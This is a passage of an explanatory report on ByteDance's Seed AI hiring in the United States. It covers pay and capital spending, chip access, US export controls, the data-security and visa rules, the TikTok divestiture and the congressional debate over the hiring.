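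ByteDance's Chinese competitors in Silicon Valley include Alibaba, which has recruited in Sunnyvale, near San Jose. Alibaba approached engineers, product managers and researchers who had worked at OpenAI and the largest American technology companies, according to *Chinese tech groups build AI teams in Silicon Valley*, OODA Loop's summary of the 2024 Financial Times report. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues found 16 MiniMax openings in San Francisco. They also found that Z.ai was advertising sales jobs aimed at winning customers in the United States, which don't compete with Seed for researchers.

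Michael Parekh, an investment adviser in Silicon Valley, told Zhang Xinyue that Chinese researchers there get frequent calls from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that the offers often exceed what they earn at American companies such as Meta. This is one person's impression, but it could be true despite Seed's lower base pay if the offers include a lot of stock.

Seed's rivals also lose staff, so departures from Seed don't necessarily mean that it is a worse place to work. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, lost four of its co-founders in a year.

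Senior AI engineers in China earn a little over $160,000 a year on average, by Zhang Xinyue's figures, and Seed's lowest US offer to a new PhD in training systems is about 50% higher. ByteDance is evidently not hiring in America to save money, and more likely wants people with experience at American laboratories who would not move to China.

### ByteDance's capital spending

*Capital spending* is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. ByteDance is private and does not publish regular accounts, so the figures come from people who spoke to journalists.

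ByteDance spent about 150 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2025. At the end of that year it planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, more than half of it on advanced chips. Both figures come from the Financial Times, as cited in SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025).

On 9 May 2026, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company had raised its planned capital spending for the year to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. One of Feng's sources attributed the increase partly to the rising price of memory chips, so some of the extra money would buy the same equipment at a higher price.

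Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion for the year, more than double the 2025 total. The $70 billion would be more than three times the Financial Times's $22 billion, so Bloomberg may have counted spending on things other than AI.

The larger figure was still only a possibility on 19 August, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), which relayed another Bloomberg report. ByteDance had also discussed $100 billion for 2027 if the economy and its business held up. The latest report, 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) from 12 November, describes a plan to invest "up to" $70 billion. ByteDance's actual spending in 2026 does not appear to be public.

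ByteDance can pay for much of this itself, though reports of its profit vary widely. Bloomberg put the 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion, while 董, citing The Information, gives $42 billion, a rise of 27%. Caixin reported a fall of more than 70%. The reports probably define profit differently, and outsiders can't reconcile them without seeing the accounts.

ByteDance's net profit fell slightly to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 while revenue rose by around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Capital spending reduces profit gradually. If servers cost $30 billion and last five years, accountants might deduct $6 billion a year, but the company still has to find most of the cash when it buys them.

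Borrowing helps fund this spending. ByteDance originally sought a $20 billion loan, but banks offered more than $30 billion and it raised $29.6 billion, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). The loan lasts three years, with an option to extend it to five, and ByteDance intended to use the additional money mainly for general corporate purposes.

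Even $70 billion would be small compared with American spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to $725 billion in 2026, according to 凤凰网.

### The cost of 100 hires

Base pay for 100 people would cost ByteDance $13.7 million a year at the lowest of its advertised salaries above ($136,800) and $61.6 million at the highest ($616,000). The next table compares these totals with the three figures for capital spending in 2026.

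| Capital spending plan for 2026 | 100 hires at $136,800 | 100 hires at $616,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) | 0.06% | 0.27% |
| 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| $70 billion | 0.02% | 0.09% |

ByteDance would spend $61.6 million on infrastructure in less than eight hours at $70 billion a year, or in about 18 hours at $30 billion a year.

The comparison is only about scale, because salaries don't come out of the capital budget. Bonuses, stock and benefits would also add to the cost of hiring. If they tripled the larger total, it would reach $185 million, or 0.6% of the $30 billion plan. But some of the nearly 100 openings were probably for interns and data analysts, who may earn less than anyone in the table.

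A lack of money is therefore very unlikely to have stopped ByteDance from filling ordinary research jobs. The company could afford to raise pay across the division. An extra $100,000 a year for each of Seed's roughly 1,000 people would cost $100 million, or 0.3% of the $30 billion plan.

Meta's reported top offer to a famous researcher works out at $75 million a year, more than the combined base pay of 100 Seed researchers at the top of the range. ByteDance could easily match one such offer, but matching 100 would cost $7.5 billion a year.

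Higher pay also can't quickly increase the number of people with rare experience. If, hypothetically, only 200 people in the world had managed a very large pretraining run, doubling their salaries would mostly move them between employers. Others could gain that experience only by working on such runs, which takes years and a great many chips.

The small percentages don't measure how much good researchers are worth. In the earlier example, better systems engineering had the same effect as adding 1,000 chips to a cluster of 10,000. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and building, the improvement is worth $40 million, enough to pay 65 researchers Seed's highest base salary for a year. One team of three engineers might achieve this in a year while another spends the year on an idea that fails.

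### Chips and data centres

ByteDance has run its own data centres in China for years and rents computing power to other companies through Volcano Engine. It is also building abroad. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* mentions a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. The Thai project alone would use up most of the $30 billion planned for 2026, so ByteDance presumably intends to spread its cost over several years.

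A Chinese company can also rent chips in other countries. Wu and colleagues found nothing about foreign cloud services in the job postings they studied, and ByteDance has not published how much capacity it rents abroad.

Nvidia's chips remain important to ByteDance, but getting them into China depends on both the US and Chinese governments. As of May 2026, the US had approved exports of Nvidia's H200, but China had not yet allowed its companies to import it, Feng reported. ByteDance was spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips, partly to reduce the risk of not being able to get Nvidia's. It is also designing its own inference chip, according to 董.

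Chinese chips are easier to adopt for inference than for pretraining. A company can run copies of a finished model on separate groups of chips, so one slow or faulty group affects only some users. In pretraining, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so a weak connection or unreliable software can hold up all of them. Wu and colleagues guessed in June that Chinese developers often used domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models.

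According to 李, Zhu Wenjia said in December that Seed had pretrained its Seed-OSS models entirely on Chinese hardware in 2025, and that the experience would help with larger runs on the next generation of chips. This is an achievement, but Seed-OSS-36B has 36 billion parameters. A 5-trillion-parameter model would be almost 140 times as large, and ByteDance has not disclosed which chips it would use for one.

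### The machines that American staff use

No public source appears to show which machines Seed's American staff use. In the San Jose listing for training-systems graduates, ByteDance mentions large clusters of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, but doesn't name a manufacturer or location. It also mentions "heterogeneous compute environments", meaning systems that combine different kinds of hardware.

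With mixed hardware, such an engineer would have to divide the work according to the chips' speeds. Suppose one group of chips processes a batch of data in one second and a slower group takes two. If both get equal batches, the fast group is idle half the time. If the fast group gets twice as much data as the slow one, they finish the same total in 1.33 seconds instead of two. The engineer would also have to keep rounding differences between the chips from disturbing the training.

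An engineer's location is little help in working out where the machines are. The chips need fast connections to one another but not to the engineer, so someone in Seattle can start a training run at a data centre in Finland and monitor the loss on a laptop.

According to 2024 reports, American offices of Chinese companies could use Nvidia's best chips in data centres inside the United States. TrendForce, summarising the Financial Times, gave this as a reason for Chinese companies to do AI work there. Seed's American staff may have the same access, but the closest evidence is two years old and concerns Chinese companies in general.

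## American law and politics around the hiring

No American law appears to forbid ByteDance from employing AI researchers in the United States, but federal rules limit what those researchers can send to colleagues in China, which computers they can use, and which foreign recruits can join them. The TikTok deal, which closed four weeks before Bloomberg's report, is much less relevant to Seed.

### What ByteDance sold and what it kept

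In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations or face a ban. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app, and ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake in the company. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists three managing investors with 15% each: the investment firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle, and the Emirati fund MGX.

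Existing ByteDance shareholders own another 30.1%, according to Caixin Global's *TikTok completes US spinoff to keep app online* (2026). Together, ByteDance and these shareholders hold half of the new company. That doesn't give ByteDance control, because the shareholders include affiliates of American firms such as Susquehanna and General Atlantic.

The joint venture protects American users' data, moderates content and retrains the recommendation algorithm on US data. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the new company. ByteDance's wholly owned American subsidiaries kept advertising, e-commerce and the links between the American app and TikTok elsewhere. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that these limits on the venture may explain its low price of about $14 billion.

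The joint venture's announcement does not mention Seed. ByteDance advertised the Seed jobs on its own careers page, and the people hired would work for ByteDance, not the joint venture. The deal's full terms could still contain something relevant, but the law firm Thompson Hine noted that the framework agreement behind President Trump's September 2025 order on the sale was not public. In May 2026, Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, was still asking the joint venture for a copy of the algorithm licence (Markey, 2026).

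The deal could affect Seed's access to data. The 2024 law rules out an "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the American app, including an agreement to share data, according to the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*. Seed should therefore not be able to get American users' private TikTok data from the joint venture to train models. Markey asked what user data would go back to ByteDance and how often. He had opposed the law, but he considered the algorithm licence exactly the kind of continuing relationship Congress had wanted to end.

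The deal also covers some of Seed's products, because the joint venture's safeguards extend to CapCut, which offers Seedance to paying American users. The 2024 law regulates apps, including any that ByteDance operates, but not research laboratories such as the one in San Jose. A new ByteDance chatbot for American users might therefore need legal review.

### Chips and rented computing power

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American export controls. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips abroad to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including ByteDance's foreign subsidiaries. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for shipments to China itself. Officials now consider applications for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead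 of starting from a presumption of refusal.

For years, Chinese companies could avoid the licence requirement by renting chips. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the view that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in a third country could buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese company use them from Beijing.

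The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely closed that route on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know that an overseas data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with a Chinese parent. The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

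A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,832. The limit is therefore about 758 H200s.

If a data centre in Finland with no other Chinese customers rented 700 H200s to ByteDance, the chips would total 11.1 million units, which is below the limit. Renting 800 would bring the total to 12.7 million, and the licence requirement would apply. Splitting the 800 between two sites wouldn't avoid the requirement if the operator networked them to work as one. The 5-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example used 10,240 chips, so ByteDance could run experiments under the limit but not train a model of that size.

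The exporter and the data centre have to comply, not the engineer in Seattle who starts the training run. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Thailand, where ByteDance has a large data-centre project, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters can avoid that requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

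ByteDance can still use overseas chips for "commercial recommender systems", such as the one that chooses videos on TikTok. This exemption covers ByteDance's older business but not Seed's model training. Liang Rubo argued in December that ByteDance's recommendation apps and newer AI products could share computing resources. The exemption may be difficult to apply if the same chips rank videos and train language models, because the data centre's operator would have to work out how much of their use is exempt.

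The new rule does not seem to cover data centres inside the United States. Delivering a chip from California to Virginia is not an export, and BIS describes the restrictions as covering overseas data centres. Seed's American staff could therefore probably keep using rented chips in US data centres, if ByteDance gives them access to any.

### Source code, know-how and deemed exports

Export controls also cover technology, meaning the information needed to develop or make a controlled product. Emailing that information to Beijing is an export, just as shipping a chip there is. A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States.

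If an engineer in San Jose shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export", and ByteDance would need a licence first. The rule would not apply if the colleague had permanent residence or had received asylum.

The rule matters only if the technology is controlled. The Commerce Control List includes know-how for designing and making advanced chips, so the rule could affect Americans who work on ByteDance's own inference chip. Most of the Seed jobs involve using chips, which takes different know-how from making them. Ordinary methods for training language models are generally not on the list.

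For a time, the list had an entry for the parameters of some very powerful models. The Biden administration created the entry in January 2025 as part of a broader rule, which the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce. The November 2026 rule deleted the entry, as Morrison Foerster explains. BIS now restricts access to the chips used to train large models much more tightly than access to the finished models.

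Sending an item that is not on the list can still require a licence, for example if the recipient is on the Entity List, a blacklist that Commerce maintains, or if the sender knows the item will help to develop weapons of mass destruction. An American who works for Seed must also avoid supporting certain military and intelligence projects, even when the technology is uncontrolled.

The Export Administration Regulations exempt published research. Technology counts as published once anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. The exemption also covers a manuscript that a researcher sends to co-authors or reviewers, if the researcher intends to make it public.

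A related exemption covers *fundamental research*, meaning work whose results scientists normally share and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A company laboratory can qualify, but only for results it intends to publish. If ByteDance decides to keep a training method secret, the method loses the exemption, though it still needs no licence unless another control applies.

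### Personal and genetic data

Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited Chinese access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. It applies to "US persons", which includes everyone in the United States and companies organised under American law. ByteDance's American subsidiary therefore has to comply, as does a Chinese citizen working for it in San Jose, even though the deemed-export rule treats that employee as a foreign person.

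The restrictions apply when a US person gives access to China or to a "covered person". That category includes companies based in China, foreigners who work for them and foreigners who live mainly in China, so it would include Seed's staff in Beijing. The rule covers collections above these sizes, adding up transfers over 12 months:

| Data about US persons | Number of people |
|---|---:|
| Human genomes or parts of them | More than 100 |
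| Other molecular data, such as a person's full set of proteins | More than 1,000 |
| Biometric identifiers, such as faces or voices | More than 1,000 |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | More than 10,000 |
| Linked identifiers, such as names with device numbers | More than 100,000 |

Removing names or encrypting the data does not exempt it. An American company may not sell any of these collections to a Chinese company. The American company may give a covered person access through an employment, investment or service agreement if it meets security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. For genomes and other molecular data, the rule prohibits even these agreements, whatever the security. The TikTok joint venture has said that it follows the agency's requirements.

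The rule doesn't cover data that anyone can download from an open repository. It also doesn't cover mouse genes or the structures of individual proteins, because they don't identify or describe a person. Most of the protein-structure work in Seed's science jobs would therefore be unaffected. A drug project that used patients' DNA to choose a target would need much more care, including at Anew Labs, which is headquartered in Shanghai.

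### Work visas

Many foreign researchers need an H-1B visa to work at Seed. Companies compete for 85,000 new visas each year, 20,000 of them reserved for people with advanced degrees from American universities. A Department of Homeland Security rule for the 2026 selection gives better-paid workers more entries in the lottery, from one at the lowest of four wage levels to four at the highest, so Seed's high salaries should help its applicants.

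In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. It did not apply to extensions or to students already in the United States who changed status there. ByteDance could therefore hire a new PhD from the University of Illinois without paying it, while hiring a graduate with the same skills from Beijing would cost $100,000 more, about 41% of the lowest base salary it advertises for new PhDs in training systems.

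Trump's proclamation was due to expire after 12 months unless he extended it, so an employer hiring in December 2026 would have to check whether the payment still applies. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story from October carried by The Straits Times, says the administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers.

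Foreign graduates of American universities have usually been able to start work on their student status instead of an H-1B. They can work for a year, and science and engineering graduates can apply for two more, which gives Seed up to three years to seek H-1Bs for them.

An employer petitioning for an H-1B must certify on the form whether it needs an export licence to share its technology with the worker. ByteDance would therefore have to consider deemed exports before a Chinese researcher joined a controlled chip project.

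### A method, some code and a genetic dataset

Suppose a researcher at Seed's San Jose laboratory sends colleagues in Beijing a published method, unpublished training code and a genetic dataset.

The method is outside the export regulations because it is in a paper that anyone can download, even if the paper describes a major advance. On a later call, however, the researcher might explain details that the paper left out, and would have to ask whether those unpublished details are controlled.

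Sending the training code is an export, even though the sender and recipients work for the same group of companies, so ByteDance has to classify the code. Code that only prepares data and trains an ordinary language model probably needs no licence, but a licence is probably required if the code includes software for designing a restricted chip. Encryption functions can trigger other rules. The project's purpose also matters, because code for a chatbot could look much the same as code for a military intelligence system.

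The researcher might avoid the question by publishing the code first, or by letting colleagues in Beijing run it on an American server. According to the Wiley alert, BIS has traditionally not treated such remote use as an export if the users can't download the software or get any code, a licence key or controlled technology. The November rule narrowed this approach for computing power, so ByteDance would be unwise to rely on it for a large training run.

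The dataset is the riskiest of the files. If it contains the DNA of 150 Americans, it is above the limit of 100, even with their names removed. A dataset with 80 people would be below the limit, but sending another 30 genomes a few months later would bring the total to 110.

It is still somewhat unclear how the rule applies to a transfer between colleagues. It covers sales of data and agreements for employment, services or investment, and an email does not obviously fit any of these. But the Beijing staff would probably have access because of their jobs or because one ByteDance company provides services to another. An exemption for transfers within a corporate group covers routine administration such as payroll, and drug research would be hard to describe that way. ByteDance's safest course would be to keep the genomes in the United States and send only conclusions that reveal nothing about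 individuals.

### The dispute over the hiring

Almost none of the public criticism is about the jobs themselves. Bloomberg's report quotes Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, as saying that "whoever attracts the best talent, wields the best chips" and trains the best algorithms would win the AI race. Ricketts was talking about the United States and China in general, at a hearing in December 2025, two months before the report.

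According to The Star, Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said ByteDance had the computing power, data and money to become a leading AI company, as well as "the explicit support of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He didn't call for limits on its hiring in the remarks Bloomberg printed.

Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at a House hearing in April 2026, also made a general accusation, that Chinese AI companies and state-backed operatives were using "increasingly aggressive methods to steal and subvert American AI". One of his examples was distillation, which ByteDance's founder has told Seed's staff not to rely on.

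The critics' best case against the hiring has to be put together from these broader worries. Researchers know things that do not appear in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to fix an unstable training run. A company in San Jose can recruit people who learned these things at Google or OpenAI and would never move to Beijing. These recruits can then explain what they know to colleagues in China, usually without breaking an export rule. Chinese law also obliges companies to support state intelligence work, so ByteDance's managers may be unable to keep a promise about what happens to that knowledge. Critics also complain that China blocks American AI products while some Chinese ones are available to Americans.

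ByteDance has not answered these points directly. Its best-known denials concern TikTok, which it says it has not used, and would not use, to collect valuable data on Americans for China or to push the views of China's leaders. Those denials don't cover research at Seed, where sharing results with Chinese colleagues is part of the job.

Even people who distrust ByteDance can argue for allowing the jobs. Researchers who work for Seed in San Jose can later move to American companies, as several former Seed researchers have done. American companies would find it harder to recruit the same people if they worked in Beijing or Singapore. Americans also benefit from Seed's published work, such as the open-source Protenix.

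The Straits Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had moved the other way. China has responded with a visa for scientists and generous grants. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, warns in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a summary of a CNA article, that restrictions will mainly hold back students, mid-career engineers and new founders. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says, meaning the knowledge people pass on by working together.

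Both sides agree that this knowledge is valuable but differ on which way it moves. That depends largely on where Seed's recruits would otherwise work. The hiring takes skills away from American developers if most recruits would have joined them, but keeps those skills in America, at least for a while, if most would have gone to Beijing. No public data on Seed's American recruits would settle this. The first seems more likely for senior people from Google or Meta, and the second for new graduates who can't get another employer to sponsor a visa.

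A ban would also be a blunt response to the critics' concern, because it would stop a biologist from working on an open protein model as well as an engineer from working on ByteDance's largest language model. Rules on particular data, technology or military uses are narrower, but they do little about general know-how.

### What Congress and the government have done since February

Congress has investigated Chinese AI but does not appear to have passed a law restricting Chinese laboratories in the United States. Two House committees opened a joint inquiry in 2026 into American companies that use Chinese models. They asked Airbnb and the programming company Cursor for information, according to *US Lawmakers Scrutinize Growing Adoption of Chinese AI Models by Enterprises* (Bordoloi, 2026).

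The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China reported on 20 November that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely because of their price, performance and flexibility, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees recommended developing an American alternative, tracking the models in use and punishing illicit copying of American ones.

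The committees concluded that American firms were "helping supply the data that trains PRC [People's Republic of China] models". Seed Global Data advertised for people in Los Angeles to manage the production of such data. A future law against selling training data to Chinese developers could therefore affect those jobs more than the research posts in San Jose.

On 18 November, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee, opposed a reported plan for Microsoft to sell AI services to ByteDance. The talks included access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026). The committee asked Microsoft for a briefing. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), he describes ByteDance as working "hand-in-hand" with the Communist Party but offers no evidence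 for this. A state-backed fund has held 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary in China since 2021, with a board seat. This formal tie is a reason for concern about influence, but it doesn't show that the party directs Seed's research.

ByteDance has also tried to influence American policy. In early 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba suggested edits, through Nvidia, to proposed American conditions for selling Nvidia chips to China, according to a congressional committee disclosure reported in The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance's unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026). Companies routinely comment on rules that affect them, but the objection here is that the customers helped shape a security measure against themselves privately, through their supplier.

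Some lawmakers want wider limits on work for China. In August, members of both parties asked the administration to bar Americans from supporting Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence and security agencies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). The request was not a rule and did not cover ordinary commercial laboratories such as Seed.

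The executive branch has done more than Congress. Besides restricting remote access to chips, the Commerce Department added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Megaspeed had been under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies have tightened access too.

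Rhodium Group estimated how different policies would change the gap between computing power in the United States and the amount available to Chinese companies. Strict enforcement would widen the gap in 2027 from six times to twelve. Under a looser policy that sends Chinese customers to American cloud companies, the gap would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to between three and five times by 2030. Strict enforcement could make Seed's systems engineers more valuable to ByteDance, which would have to get more out of its existing chips if it couldn't get new ones.

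Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's chatbot from government devices in early 2025, but such bans don't affect who can work for a Chinese company. It is unclear whether any state has gone further since Bloomberg's report. Federal policy may shift in January 2027, when Democrats, who won the midterm elections, take control of Congress and new chairs take over the House committees.

### China's own restrictions

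China also controls technology exports. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology to a list of exports that need government permission, and Gordon notes that Beijing would have had to approve an outright sale of TikTok's algorithm. Licensing the algorithm to the joint venture made that problem easier to avoid. The 2020 additions also included some technology for AI interfaces, so ByteDance might need Beijing's permission before sending certain code to San Jose.

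The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese officials were also advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. The advice was not a legal ban, and it isn't clear whether it reached anyone at Seed. If it did, American staff would have fewer chances to work in person with their colleagues from China.

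Transfers of genetic data face barriers in both directions. Chinese rules on human genetic resources require organisations to notify the authorities before giving such data to foreign organisations, and some transfers need a security review. A drug-discovery team with members in Shanghai and San Jose could therefore be barred from freely sending patients' genomes from either office to the other.
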